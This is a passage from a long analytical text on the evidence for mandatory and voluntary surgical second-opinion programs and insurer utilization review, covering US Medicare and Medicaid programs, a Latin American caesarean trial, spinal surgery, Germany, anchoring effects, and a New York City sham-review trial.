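Medicare tried voluntary second opinions at about the same time, under a national program that the HHS Office of Inspector General dates to September 1978. It ran demonstration projects in New York and Michigan, where it waived the patient's share of the consultation fee. In New York, 1,763 patients used the project in one year, equal to 1.2 percent of the roughly 142,000 who had surgery. In Michigan, there were 116 second opinions and about 44,000 operations, so the consultations could have prevented at most 0.3 percent of operations.

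Abt later estimated the projects' actual effect on elective surgery at 0.04 percent. The New York project wasn't cost-effective because advertising was expensive. A national campaign handed out more than 9 million brochures but did little better at reaching patients, and its telephone line received about 1,000 inquiries a month.

Cost doesn't seem to have been the main reason patients went without second opinions. In New York, 20 percent of Medicare patients whose doctors recommended elective surgery already got second opinions from doctors they chose themselves, while only 2 percent went through the demonstration. Most of the rest may not have wanted one or may have feared offending their doctors. Norman Harberger, an executive at the chemical company Rohm & Haas, told the senators that his company had offered for years to pay for second opinions, but employees very rarely asked for them.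 When the company later negotiated a mandatory rule with a union, the union's leaders said members were much more comfortable saying their insurance required a second opinion than admitting they doubted the first.

Such a small program could not have had much of a sentinel effect either. New York surgeons already knew that about one Medicare patient in five would seek a second opinion, and the demonstration raised that chance by about two percentage points. In Massachusetts, by contrast, surgeons expected a review of every listed operation on a Medicaid patient.

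### From a recommended mandate to withdrawal

In March 1983 Kusserow's office, the HHS Office of Inspector General, recommended mandatory second opinions for both Medicare and Medicaid and put the savings at $157 million a year. Kusserow gave rounder figures in 1985, about $60 million for Medicaid and $90 million for Medicare, based on nine operations. The Medicaid estimate could draw on results from the states, but nobody had tried a mandatory program in Medicare. In a May 1983 memo, HCFA's research office called the original estimates "rough around the edges" but agreed that some form of mandatory Medicare program was worth starting, with a three-year evaluation. HCFA rejected the recommendation and asked for further study.

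Michigan reported a drop of about 35 percent in seven operations. Wisconsin reported a 33 percent drop and savings of $22 for every dollar spent on its program. But the agencies responsible for the programs produced these figures themselves, and Michigan's study was preliminary.

By 1985 HCFA was citing its Massachusetts evaluation to argue against a mandate. Scott argued that any serious oversight should produce the same savings, since most of them came from the sentinel effect. Medicare had just set up peer review organizations, contractors that reviewed hospital cases and could deny payment, and he expected them to deter surgeons just as well.

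Kusserow disagreed because the peer reviewers read the records without examining the patient. They also didn't cover outpatient surgery, which was becoming more common, and each organization chose its own list of operations to review. His objections matter if surgeons respond to the quality of the review and not just to being reviewed. A surgeon has less to fear from a reviewer who reads only the file the surgeon wrote. But a reviewer who can stop payment may worry him more than a consultant whose advice Harrison is free to ignore.

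Senator Heinz suggested a controlled experiment to compare peer review with and without mandatory second opinions. He pointed out that even if the review organizations met all their targets, second opinions might still save more. Scott said that no such experiment was planned, although HCFA might consider one later.

In 1986 HCFA proposed a mandate after all, though only for Medicaid. The regulation would have made every state require second opinions for at least ten common elective operations, unless the state had another form of review that was cost-effective and prevented unneeded surgery. Congress barred HCFA from issuing a final rule until 180 days after the agency reported on the subject. HCFA reported in June 1989 but made no recommendation, and in 1990 it tentatively decided to drop the regulation.

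Fourteen state Medicaid programs required second opinions for surgery in 1990, but their rules varied widely, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*. Washington covered two operations, while Oregon covered all elective inpatient surgery. Few states regularly updated their lists of covered operations, and some hadn't changed them since the early 1980s. Six states let the consultant who gave the second opinion perform the operation. Missouri and Tennessee required only that the consultant have a medical license.

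Nonconfirmation rates varied just as widely. Eight states supplied recent figures, which ranged from 0.59 percent in Oregon to 10.6 percent in Michigan and averaged 4.9 percent. Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota had the lowest rates, and all three refused to pay for surgery after a negative second opinion. In the other five states, Medicaid paid anyway. Consultants may have been less willing to object when the patient would then lose coverage for the surgery. Surgeons facing a binding review may also have proposed fewer doubtful operations. Oregon's rate was probably low in part because its program covered many operations that doctors rarely disagree about.

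Michigan ended its program in October 1990. Officials said that half of the patients who received a negative second opinion had the surgery anyway. A separate review of hospital admissions had found only about 3 percent of the operations it examined medically unnecessary, and the state expected to save money by merging the second-opinion program into it. The officials also thought that doctors had changed their habits as they got used to peer review. They considered second opinions an appropriate response eleven years earlier, but no longer. (The Inspector General's 1992 report dates Michigan's program to 1976 but also calls it eleven years old. The latter fits better with Kusserow's testimony that it began in January 1980.)

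Wisconsin kept its program, but later evaluations were less favorable. The 1981 evaluation found large savings, and a second in 1985 found that the program broke even. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison then began a third, using data from 1987 and 1988. They first studied two of the ten operations and found that the program reduced the number of both but saved more than it cost for only one.

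Colorado was the exception. Its evaluators found that people covered by a second-opinion program had lower rates of two operations than a demographically similar group without one, but the rates may have differed before the program began. The organization that did the evaluation also provided medical review to Medicare and Medicaid, so it had some interest in a favorable result.

Most other states had already chosen a different form of review. Thirty-four of them and the District of Columbia used precertification or preadmission review, and 22 of the 34 had considered mandatory second opinions. Fourteen of the 22 had no plans to introduce them, and almost half of those 14 had concluded that second opinions weren't cost-effective.

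In February 1992 the HHS Office of Inspector General supported withdrawing the mandate it had once recommended. It still held that the evidence of savings had been clear in 1986, but found the current evidence limited and inconclusive. That was a generous reading of the earlier evidence, much of which came from before-and-after comparisons. The Office also noted that a state could avoid the mandate by showing that its own review worked at least as well as second opinions, but that second-opinion programs had produced too few results to serve as a standard.

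### Had the programs stopped working, or had surgeons changed?

Michigan's complaint that half of the patients ignored the advice is weak evidence that its program had stopped working. The program had always left the decision to patients, and about half of those who received a negative opinion in Massachusetts and Washington also had surgery. With a nonconfirmation rate of 10.6 percent, the half who followed the advice made up about 5 percent of all patients reviewed. Some of them would have skipped surgery anyway, but the share is larger than the 3 percent that Abt had attributed to negative opinions in Massachusetts.

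Wisconsin's results are harder to dismiss, but its first and third evaluations seem to have measured different things. The 1981 figure included the whole drop in surgery, so it would have captured any sentinel effect as well as the effects of other changes. The later researchers estimated how many patients gave up surgery after a second opinion and compared their medical costs with those of patients who had surgery. They would have missed any operation that a surgeon never proposed. In Massachusetts, leaving out the sentinel effect would have turned a return of $4.33 per dollar into a loss. The same omission could explain part of the decline in Wisconsin's measured savings. Savings could also have shrunk because more surgery had moved out of hospitals, so Medicaid saved less on each avoided operation.

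Michigan's officials believed that surgeons had changed, which would also fit the private insurers' experience. The low average nonconfirmation rate in 1990 suggests the same, although the states covered different operations. Michigan's own rate was almost as high as Boston's 11.3 percent more than a decade earlier, but it could have stayed high while its surgeons improved a great deal, because consultants sometimes reject needed operations. If they wrongly reject 8 percent of them, as in the first invented example, the nonconfirmation rate is 8 percent even when surgeons never propose an unneeded operation. Oregon's consultants must have made such mistakes far less often, since they rejected fewer than 1 percent of all proposals.

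It is more likely that surgeons had changed than that second opinions had lost their effect. As in New York, it is less clear how much of the change the second-opinion programs caused.

Because Michigan stopped its program, researchers could have compared its rates for the listed operations after October 1990 with rates in states that kept their programs. The Inspector General's office wanted HCFA to collect data from every state to judge which forms of review worked. HCFA refused to require this data collection, at least until it had finished another report to Congress, due in January 1993.

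## Later tests of second opinions: caesarean section and spinal surgery

Few of the American programs had a control group, so they never showed how much surgery a mandatory second opinion prevents. A randomized test was later run in Latin America, where caesarean rates were among the highest in the world. Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, matched 36 hospitals in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt a second-opinion rule. Eighteen were in Argentina, eight in Brazil, four each in Cuba and Mexico, and two in Guatemala. The researchers hoped to cut the caesarean rate by a quarter without harming mothers or babies.

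The trial randomized hospitals instead of individual women, so it could capture general changes in doctors' habits that a comparison of women within the same hospital would mostly miss.

### The caesarean trial

Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, and 149,276 women gave birth in them between October 1998 and June 2000. London reports in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* that nearly all the hospitals were public or nonprofit and that each had a caesarean rate of at least 15 percent. In the second-opinion hospitals, a doctor who decided on a nonemergency caesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher clinical status. The two discussed the case using evidence-based guidelines written for the purpose, and the first doctor made the final decision.

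Doctors followed the rule for 88 percent of nonemergency caesareans. The consultant agreed with the first doctor 96 percent of the time, and the second opinion changed the decision in only 2 percent of cases. As in Massachusetts and Michigan, about half of the negative opinions had no effect.

The caesarean rate nevertheless fell by 7.3 percent relative to the control hospitals (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 14.5 percent). Almost all of the fall was in caesareans during labor. Published accounts express the effect in several ways that seem inconsistent, but the starting rates in the second-opinion hospitals explain most of the differences.

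| Type of caesarean | Share of deliveries before the rule | Relative change | Change per 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | −7.3% | −19 |
| During labor | 17% | −12.6% | −21 |
| Planned | about 9% | +2% | +2 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The researchers estimated 22 fewer caesareans during labor per 1,000 deliveries, and rounding in the starting rate probably explains why the column shows 21. London quotes them as giving 22 per 1,000 "women in labour", which would be about 20 per 1,000 deliveries if planned caesareans made up 9 percent of deliveries. She also applies the 7 percent to nonemergency caesareans only, whereas the trial's abstract gives it for the overall caesarean rate, the main outcome.

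The uncertainty in the estimate matters more than these differences in wording. The interval runs from about 0.5 to 38 caesareans prevented per 1,000 deliveries. The second-opinion hospitals also started with a higher rate of caesareans during labor than the control hospitals (17 against 15 percent), so part of their larger fall could have been a return to a more typical rate.

If the second opinions reversed 2 percent of decisions, those reversals explain at most about 2 of the 7 percentage points. Some of the rest may have been a sentinel effect. The evidence for that is stronger here than in the similar Massachusetts calculation, because a national trend would have affected the control hospitals too. But the second-opinion hospitals also received guidelines, which may have changed doctors' practice whether or not a colleague would check their decisions. The interval is also wide enough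 that the true total effect might be no more than 2 percent, in which case the reversals could explain all of it.

Caesareans that depended on a judgement during labor fell most, by 29 percent for those done for the mother's health, 22 percent for fetal distress and 20 percent for slow labor. Planned caesareans didn't fall. Doctors often plan a caesarean because the mother has had one before, and a colleague who follows the same convention has little reason to object.

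Althabe and colleagues found no significant difference in stillbirths, newborn deaths, maternal deaths or intensive care for mothers or babies. Frequent harm is therefore unlikely, but rare harm would be hard to detect. If half of the 70,410 women in the second-opinion hospitals gave birth after the rule began, the rule prevented roughly 770 caesareans. If one in a hundred of those operations would have averted a death or serious injury, there would be about eight extra cases among 35,000 births, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

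### Whether the gain was worth the trouble

The *Lancet* published the trial alongside a comment by Porter and Bhattacharya (2004), *Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections*, whose subtitle included the phrase "marginal benefit". The effect was small compared with the 25 percent reduction the researchers had hoped for. In the trial report, they argued that 22 fewer caesareans per 1,000 women was still a useful gain from a policy that harmed nobody, though hospitals would have to weigh the cost.

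Avoiding each caesarean probably took only modest effort. With a caesarean rate of about 24 percent after the rule began, 1,000 deliveries would need at most about 210 consultations, or about eleven for each operation avoided. A consultation between two doctors on a maternity ward takes far less effort than sending Greta Harrison across New York to see another surgeon. Women didn't seem to mind the rule, as close to nine in ten in both groups said they would use the same hospital again.

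A stronger objection is that the effect may not last. The trial measured results over six months, and the shorter hospital stays in New Jersey in 1963 lasted only about that long before doctors returned to their old habits. Obstetricians might do the same if they notice that colleagues agree with them 96 percent of the time.

Other policies might also achieve more. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section* (Chapman, Nagle and colleagues, 2019) pooled six trials of care led by midwives from pregnancy until after the birth, and found a 17 percent lower risk of caesarean. Many of those women were already at low risk, and changing who leads maternity care is a bigger undertaking than requiring a second opinion. A closer comparison is a trial in 32 Canadian hospitals, which tested training, audits of the reasons for caesareans and feedback to staff.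 This program lowered the odds of a caesarean by 10 percent without requiring anyone to approve or discuss a case in advance. If the guidelines caused most of the reduction in Latin America, the mandatory consultation may have been unnecessary.

Chapman and colleagues found no other eligible study of mandatory second opinions for caesareans and called for more studies. A trial that introduced guidelines in every hospital, but consultations in only half of them, would separate the effect of the consultations from that of the guidelines.

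Such a trial should also include private hospitals, where doctors are more likely to earn extra by operating. Of the doctors who had worked under the rule, 87 percent thought it was feasible in public hospitals, but only 41 percent thought it was in private ones. Second opinions may therefore be hardest to introduce in the hospitals where a fee is most likely to influence the decision.

### Two insurers' programs for back surgery

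Surgeons usually have a financial interest in back surgery, and doctors disagree widely about it. Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues (2022), in *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, found 12 studies, in which the second opinion supported surgery for between 0 and 83 percent of patients, though the study with no agreement covered only 11 patients. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a Brazilian study by Lenza and colleagues, doctors disagreed even about the diagnosis. A physiatrist (a doctor who treats such conditions without surgery) and a surgeon who didn't operate on spines reached the first surgeon's diagnosis in only 53 percent of 485 patients. They concluded that 87 patients didn't have a spinal problem.

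None of the 12 studies was a randomized trial, and Ferreira and colleagues rated 11 of them poor in quality. Two of the studies described American insurers that required patients to see a physiatrist before a surgeon. This requirement has the same purpose as a second opinion, although the physiatrist comes first. At one insurer, studied by Fox and colleagues, back operations fell by 29 percent, from 2.7 to 1.9 per 1,000 members. At the other, studied by Goodman and colleagues, they rose by 9 percent, from 68 to 74 per 100,000.

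Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the choice of physiatrist may explain the difference. The insurer in Fox's study used 54 physiatrists at approved spine centers, while the insurer in Goodman's accepted a visit to any physiatrist within the previous six months. Patients might treat that kind of visit as a formality.

Another possible explanation is the difference in starting rates. Fox's insurer began with 270 operations per 100,000 members, four times the rate at Goodman's. Some of the gap could come from how the studies counted operations, but an insurer with that much surgery probably had more unneeded surgery to prevent. It may also have started its program because the rate was unusually high, in which case some of the fall might have happened anyway.

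The length of follow-up matters too. Fox's data ended in 2010. Goodman's ran from 2008 to 2013. They also showed a fall, of about 9 percent, in 2011, but by 2013 the rate was 9 percent above its starting level. Goodman suspected that the program had only delayed operations. A recession could have produced the same pattern at both insurers if people put off elective surgery around 2009 and had it when their finances recovered.

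The rise in back surgery at Goodman's insurer doesn't show that the program failed, because there was no control group. If the rate would have grown by 3 percent a year without the program, it would have reached about 79 per 100,000 by 2013, and the actual rate of 74 would be a 6 percent reduction. If the rate would otherwise have stayed flat, the program either had no effect or increased surgery.

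Fewer operations don't necessarily mean lower spending. Physiatrists don't operate, so they have no motive to recommend surgery, but they sell other services and may have a motive to recommend injections. Fox's insurer reported savings of more than $14 million in a year. At Goodman's insurer, however, the cost of care before surgery rose from $4,338 to $7,940 per patient, and spinal injections were the largest part of the increase.

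### California's injured workers

California had a better comparison group, largely because of missed paperwork. Its workers' compensation system, which pays for injuries at work, was the most expensive in the country in 2003, and employers complained about the amount of back surgery. A state commission later estimated that such surgery was 60 to 110 percent more common among injured Californians than in other states' systems or under ordinary health insurance. The legislature let employers object to a proposed operation. When one did, the state randomly picked one of the six nearest spinal surgeons on its list, who had to examine the worker before advising against surgery.

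The commission hired researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to evaluate the process (CHSWC, 2007). The state had rejected more than half of employers' requests in 2005, mostly because employers missed a ten-day deadline or filed the wrong papers. The researchers surveyed workers about a year after the request, including both those whose employers' requests were accepted and those whose employers' requests were rejected. All had a doctor who recommended surgery and an employer who objected, but only some had gone through the state's process.

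By then, 65.2 percent of the workers in the process had had surgery, compared with 63.6 percent of the others. Back problems had improved about equally often in both groups. The commission concluded that the process accomplished "little or nothing" that employers and workers couldn't arrange themselves.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that second opinions don't work. Most of the comparison group also got one (68 or 88 percent, depending on which of the report's figures is right), so the study compared a formal second opinion with an informal one. Employers could also use ordinary utilization review, which the same law had introduced. The study was also small, with 161 workers in one group and 129 in the other, and could have missed a difference in surgery rates of about ten percentage points in either direction.

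The researchers called only the difference in employment statistically significant. Of the workers who went through the process, 24.1 percent were back at work, compared with 34.1 percent of the rest. The commission thought the process had probably delayed treatment. But the workers who went through it had also been hurt longer ago, with an average of 1,840 days between injury and request, compared with 1,337 for the others. People with older injuries may be less likely to return to work with or without the process. The employment gap also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance when calculated from the published group sizes.

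If the process made surgeons more cautious, both groups could have benefited, and the survey would not have detected that benefit. Hospital admissions for back surgery under workers' compensation fell by about 20 percent between 2001 and 2005, but the decline began well before the process started in 2004 and didn't speed up afterwards.

Washington State's experience suggests that review can deter requests even when reviewers seldom refuse them. Reviewers there rejected only 2 percent of requests for MRI scans, and the reviews cost twice what they saved in refused scans, so the state stopped them in 1999. CHSWC estimated that the number of spinal scans then jumped by about 19 percent. There was no control group, and MRI use was spreading quickly in those years, but a gradual trend less readily explains a sudden jump.

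A California worker's outcome may have depended heavily on which consultant the state picked. The consultants supported surgery in about half of their reports, but a few seemed to approve nearly every operation and others almost none. CHSWC warned that the numbers were small. Random selection prevents employers from choosing a consultant who always opposes surgery, but a worker can still be assigned one by chance.

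The commission proposed either abolishing the process or keeping it only as a protection for workers who wanted to challenge a refusal.

### Germany's right to a second opinion

Since 2015, German law has entitled people with statutory insurance, about 85 percent of the population, to an independent second opinion before certain elective operations. The right covers operations that surgeons may be offering too freely, judging by their growing numbers. According to *Analysis of second opinion programs* (Könsgen, Prediger and colleagues, 2021), it took effect in 2019 for hysterectomies and tonsil operations, and the authorities added shoulder arthroscopy and knee replacement in 2020. Patients may decline the second opinion.

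Many insurers offer further programs of their own, but few people use them. Könsgen and colleagues found a median of 31 users a year per program, although only 19 percent of insurers answered the survey. In about half of the programs, the consultant only read documents, and two-thirds of the programs barred the consultant from performing the operation.

A pilot program for knee replacement in Bavaria had similarly few users. Weigl, Pietzner and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a medical second opinion programme on patients’ decision*, counted 215 patients in a little over three years, from an insurer with more than 3.5 million members. Germans have over 200 knee replacements per 100,000 people each year, so an insurer of that size would pay for about 7,000 a year. On those figures, fewer than 1 percent of its knee replacement patients used the program, too few to give surgeons reason for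 concern.

The consultant in Munich recommended a new knee right away for only 40 percent of the 141 patients who joined the study. For another 40 percent he recommended surgery later if the knee got worse, and for 20 percent no surgery. The first doctors may have agreed with some of the recommendations to wait, since not all of them had recommended an immediate operation. Agreement was even lower in *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, where consultants confirmed about a third of all first recommendations and 26 percent of those for knees. Like patients in New York's voluntary programs, these patients had chosen to seek a second opinion, and many probably already had doubts.

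In Munich, the consultation may have increased demand for surgery. Before it, 46 patients wanted the operation, 35 did not and 56 were undecided. Afterwards, 28 of the undecided patients wanted it and 14 did not. Four patients switched from wanting surgery to not wanting it, and five switched the other way. Patients' average confidence in their decision rose from 5.4 to 7.8 out of 10. Judged by what an informed patient would choose, the consultation could be a success even if the insurer paid for more operations. But without a comparison group or later follow-up, Weigl and colleagues couldn't tell whether the patients chose well.

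### When the second doctor knows the first opinion

In most of these programs, the consultant knows what the first doctor recommended. That can cause anchoring, in which the second judgement moves towards the first. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, tested for this effect in 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel. Each read eight invented cases and chose among treatments. One group in each specialty learned what another doctor had advised, and a control group did not.

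Surgeons who knew the other doctor had suggested an intervention tended to choose a more invasive treatment than the control group did. Their odds of doing so were about 1.44 times as high (confidence interval 1.12 to 1.85), and the effect was significant in four of the eight cases. Among neurologists, the odds ratio was 1.09, indistinguishable from no effect. Experience made no difference in either specialty. The survey was exploratory and the cases were hypothetical, so it can't show how often anchoring leads to a real operation.

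An earlier conference abstract, *Are Second-Opinions Objective?* (Vashitz, Davidovitch and Pliskin, 2010), reported that the surgeons chose more conservative treatment when they read that the patient planned to seek a second opinion. The sentinel effect predicts this shift, which could not have come from anyone being deterred by an appointment or form. But the abstract doesn't give the size of the shift, and it reported no shift among neurologists.

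Better evidence of anchoring comes from pathologists. In an experiment described in UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, 149 of them diagnosed skin biopsies and then, more than a year later, unknowingly diagnosed the same ones again. The second time, they saw another pathologist's diagnosis for a random selection of the biopsies. This diagnosis was always either more severe or less severe than their own earlier one, and their new diagnoses moved towards it, sometimes away from a correct answer. This happened even among pathologists who had said that first diagnoses never influenced them. Joann Elmore, who led the study, recommends hiding the first opinion from the second doctor if the aim is an independent diagnosis.

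Blinding of this kind is easy with a slide or a scan. It is harder with Harrison, who is seeing the consultant only because a surgeon wants to remove her gallbladder. The program could withhold the surgeon's name and reasons, but the consultant would still know the recommendation. To hide that too, the program would have to send him some patients whose doctors had not recommended surgery. That would be expensive, but it would also address Pauly's complaint that consultants only saw patients already referred for surgery.

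Blinding also makes consultants' mistakes matter more. Suppose a blinded consultant would reject 70 percent of unneeded operations and 8 percent of needed ones, but would withhold half of his objections if he knew the first opinion.

| 1,000 proposed operations | Unneeded ones rejected | Needed ones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 250 unneeded, blinded | 175 | 60 |
| 250 unneeded, not blinded | 88 | 30 |
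| 50 unneeded, blinded | 35 | 76 |
| 50 unneeded, not blinded | 18 | 38 |

Blinding doubles the consultant's rejections of both needed and unneeded operations. It helps if those rejections do more good than harm, which is more likely when many of the proposed operations are unneeded. If few are, blinding mostly increases the number of patients who are wrongly advised against surgery.

Blinding would also not help with errors that doctors share because of similar training, or with those they make independently. A consultant in California who opposed almost all back surgery would presumably have opposed it even without knowing the first doctor's opinion. Skill also has limits. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a study of 240 skin lesions, errors were least common when specialists gave every opinion, but disagreement about the earliest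 melanomas persisted under every arrangement.

Courtesy, as well as anchoring, may lead some consultants to agree with the first doctor. Greenfield, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Orthopedic surgeons’ and neurologists’ attitudes towards second opinions*, interviewed 35 Israeli specialists, many of whom considered it forbidden to give a second opinion on a colleague's patient within the same hospital. One called it a "crime". The Latin American trial required doctors to discuss each case face to face, so courtesy could also have contributed to their 96 percent agreement. Concealing the first doctor's name might reduce this effect, but that is hardly possible on a maternity ward.

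The first opinion can also contain useful information. Harrison's surgeon may have watched her condition worsen for a year, while the consultant sees her once. Vashitz and colleagues acknowledge that considering an earlier opinion may lead to a better decision. A program could get an independent second opinion and still use the first by asking the consultant to write down his own view before he reads the surgeon's. The two could then compare their reasons.

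## Insurers' review of hospital care and the New York City trial of sham review

A second opinion requires an appointment with another physician, but by the late 1980s most large American employers' health plans relied mainly on nurses who reviewed care by telephone, using a list of criteria, and never met the patient. Medicare had tried something similar in the 1970s with Professional Standards Review Organizations, federally supported groups of physicians that checked hospital care for public programs. Some of these groups assessed patients before admission. Peer review organizations, which HCFA preferred to mandatory second opinions, later replaced them.

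### From the first call to the last hospital day

The Los Angeles Times' *RX or Red Tape?* reported that about 200 independent firms were reviewing care for insurers in 1989, all in much the same way. The patient or someone in the surgeon's office called a toll-free number, and a nurse at a computer compared the proposed treatment with the firm's criteria. If the nurse was unsure, she passed the case to the firm's physician adviser, who could approve the admission from the nurse's notes or call the surgeon for more detail. The firm could also ask for a second opinion or refuse to pay. Medicare's reviewers made every effort to speak to the patient's own doctor before refusing, so that the doctor could explain anything missing from the notes.

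If the firm approves the admission, it also decides how many hospital days the insurer will cover. Pamela Craig, a surgeon in San Gabriel, California, had a gallbladder patient for whom the reviewer allowed three days, counting the day of surgery. When the three days were up, the patient still couldn't eat and needed injections for pain. A nurse from the review firm called Craig to ask why the patient was still in the hospital, and told her that other doctors managed to get their patients out.

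Calls like this are part of concurrent review, which continues until the patient goes home. Jackie Feldkamp, who handled insurance for a gynecologist in Torrance, said the firms usually agreed to an extra day if she cited a fever, a catheter or an intravenous line, but not if she said only that the patient was elderly and lived alone. Strict criteria can make the files that reviewers depend on less accurate. An internist admitted to the newspaper that he stretched the truth in charts to keep patients in the hospital for observation.

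Concurrent review can also take a lot of effort without changing the patient's treatment. In another of the Institute of Medicine's vignettes, a reviewer calls the hospital every third day while Michael Travers recovers from a heart attack. The calls annoy his physician, who never has to change the treatment, and Travers worries about the bill.

In 1977, California's Medicaid program approved ten days in the hospital for a surgical patient named Wickline. After she had complications and two more operations, her doctor asked for eight more days. A nurse and a physician adviser allowed four and left the spaces for their reasons blank on the form. Her surgeon discharged her when the four days ended. In the lawsuit that followed, the court said that payers could be legally accountable when badly designed cost controls led to inappropriate medical decisions.

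Delays in approving care can be dangerous even when the insurer refuses nothing, and a count of wrongful refusals would not include them. Robert Bartlett was due to receive a pacemaker on April 24, 1989, but his insurer first asked for a written request. He died of a heart attack on May 5. The insurer later said that the letter had sat in its mail room until May 8 and that he hadn't needed written approval. His cardiologist couldn't say whether the pacemaker would have saved him.

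### Hospital use was already falling

Review firms advertised large effects. One firm told the Institute of Medicine's committee that employees and dependents at three corporate clients spent about a third fewer days in the hospital two years after review began. Deere & Company, the farm machinery maker, reported a 21 percent fall over three years and savings of $11 for every dollar it spent.

But hospital use by people under 65 had begun to fall in the late 1970s, and the decline accelerated in the 1980s. Doctors could safely do more procedures without an overnight stay, there were more outpatient facilities to do them in, and Medicare had begun paying hospitals a fixed amount per admission. Employers also made changes besides introducing review. Deere's staff visited individual hospitals to discuss bed use, and the company began offering membership in health maintenance organizations at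 the time it introduced review.

Studies with a comparison group found much smaller effects.

| Insurer or review firm | Change in hospital days with review | Change without review |
|---|---|---|
| Health Data Institute, for an insurance company | −14% | −7% |
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, 1983–1985 | −24% | −12% |
| Aetna | about −4% | about −2% |

In all three cases, hospital days fell about half as much without review as with it. A before-and-after study would have made the program's effect look about twice as large as the difference between the groups.

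Even that difference may be too large in Massachusetts. The insurer first offered review as an option in 1984, so it calculated the 24 percent fall by comparing people who had the option in 1985 with everyone in the traditional plan in 1983. If employers with healthier workers were more likely to choose review, those workers would have used less hospital care even without it.

Aetna's admissions fell by nearly 8 percent in groups with review and 1 percent in groups without it. The gap in hospital days was much smaller, probably because review mostly prevented short stays. Aetna's researchers estimated gross savings of about 12 percent, but the combined cost of hospital care and outpatient surgery grew only four percentage points less in the reviewed groups. The researchers had not yet analyzed data from before the program, so some of the 12 percent may reflect differences that already existed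 between the groups.

Savings on hospital care can also be offset by higher costs elsewhere. Blue Cross of Greater Philadelphia introduced review through its contracts with area hospitals. Between 1984 and 1986, inpatient days at those hospitals fell by 23 percent, while days at hospitals without contracts rose by 28 percent. Most of the hospitals without contracts specialized in mental health, rehabilitation and similar care, so review did not necessarily cause the increase. Among employers in Houston, plans with utilization review had lower inpatient but higher outpatient charges, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute's brief *Issues in Health Care Cost Management* (1991).

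These studies are hard to use as evidence about unneeded services, because a program could cut hospital days substantially by moving operations to outpatient care without preventing any induced demand. The committee found that almost all the research concerned where, when and for how long patients received care. Review of whether they needed a particular procedure was too new for anyone to have evaluated it properly.

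### A saving that did not grow

Feldstein, Wickizer and Wheeler tried more carefully to isolate the effect of review. In papers published from 1988 onwards, they used one insurer's claims to compare employers that had review with those that did not. They controlled for some differences in patients' conditions, employees' characteristics, local health care markets and insurance benefits.

For 1984 to 1986, they estimated that review reduced admissions by 13 percent, hospital days by 11 percent and total medical spending by 6 percent. (Another summary of their work gives 8 percent for hospital days and 6 to 8 percent for spending.) As at Aetna, days fell less than admissions. Spending fell least, as expected, since hospital care is only part of total spending and some patients receive outpatient care instead.

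They found that review reduced spending once but had little effect on how fast it grew afterwards. Premiums for conventional insurance rose by an average of 11 percent between 1987 and 1988. At that rate, an employer whose spending fell by 6 percent would be back to its old spending in about seven months. It would still be paying 6 percent less than without review, but a benefits manager looking at the bills might well conclude that review had stopped working.

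Medicaid data suggest the effect could last longer. Between 1977 and 1984, inflation-adjusted inpatient spending rose 1.4 percent a year in states with prior authorization and 6.5 percent a year in states without it. Zuckerman, who analyzed these data, linked prior authorization to a 2.7 percent annual reduction in the number of people receiving hospital care, after controlling for several other policies. States that adopted prior authorization may still have been more determined to hold down spending in ways he didn't measure.

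In the private insurer's data, employers with high hospital use before review had significant reductions, while those with low use did not. This makes sense if high use is a sign of unneeded care, though some of the high-use employers may just have had an unusual year.

Review could also have changed how doctors treated patients in the comparison group, which would make its effect look smaller. Some people in the industry likened this spillover to herd immunity and thought that reviewing half to three-quarters of insured patients might change the care of the rest. Nobody had tested the idea systematically, but it could explain why actuaries lowered their estimates of the savings. They seem to have first expected premiums to be 5 to 10 percent lower for companies that adopted review, and later only 1 to 5 percent lower for new adopters. Doctors may already have changed their habits by the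 time those companies joined. The actuaries may also have underestimated how much outpatient care and higher hospital prices would offset the savings.

If the benefit does spread, an employer has a reason to drop its own program and rely on everyone else's, and the committee thought some might. A decade later, in November 1999, United HealthCare announced that it was making advance authorization of hospital services "obsolete", but others in the industry reacted with little excitement (Heimoff, 1999, *What if They Threw a Revolution And No Health Plans Showed Up?*).

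### Costs that the insurer did not pay

The Institute's committee found no study of private review that measured the time doctors and hospitals spent on it, but that time was clearly substantial. The American Hospital Association said a hospital might deal with 50 to 250 review organizations, and the Mayo Clinic expected to spend at least half a million dollars on meeting their requirements in 1988. In an American Medical Association survey, a fifth of physicians said they and their staff spent more than six hours a day on complex paperwork for patients' health plans, though only some of this paperwork was for review. William Plested, a heart surgeon who led the California Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times he could wait on the telephone for an hour and would have to start again if he hung up.

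Some review firms also overstated what they saved. They took the number of hospital days a doctor requested, subtracted the number they approved and multiplied the difference by the average cost of a day. A surgeon who expects bargaining might ask for five days when he wants three. If the reviewer approves three, the firm records two days saved, even though the patient stays as long as the surgeon intended. Even when review shortens a stay, using the average cost overstates the savings, because patients usually need less care on their last days in the hospital.

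The limited evidence on patients' health did not point to serious harm. One study followed Medicare patients after reviewers declined to certify their proposed hospital stays, and found no appreciable harm. In the American Medical Association's survey, almost a third of the physicians who responded believed that a delay or refusal had made a patient's condition worse. However, only 30 percent of those surveyed responded, and doctors who disliked review were probably more likely to do so. The committee said that the absence of documented cases of harm was weak evidence of safety.

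### A placebo for utilization review

New York City had a fee-for-service health plan, which paid doctors separately for each service. In 1989, half of its members received a sham review instead of a real one. The sham review was like a placebo in a drug trial. Approval was still requested, but the reviewer didn't try to change the treatment.

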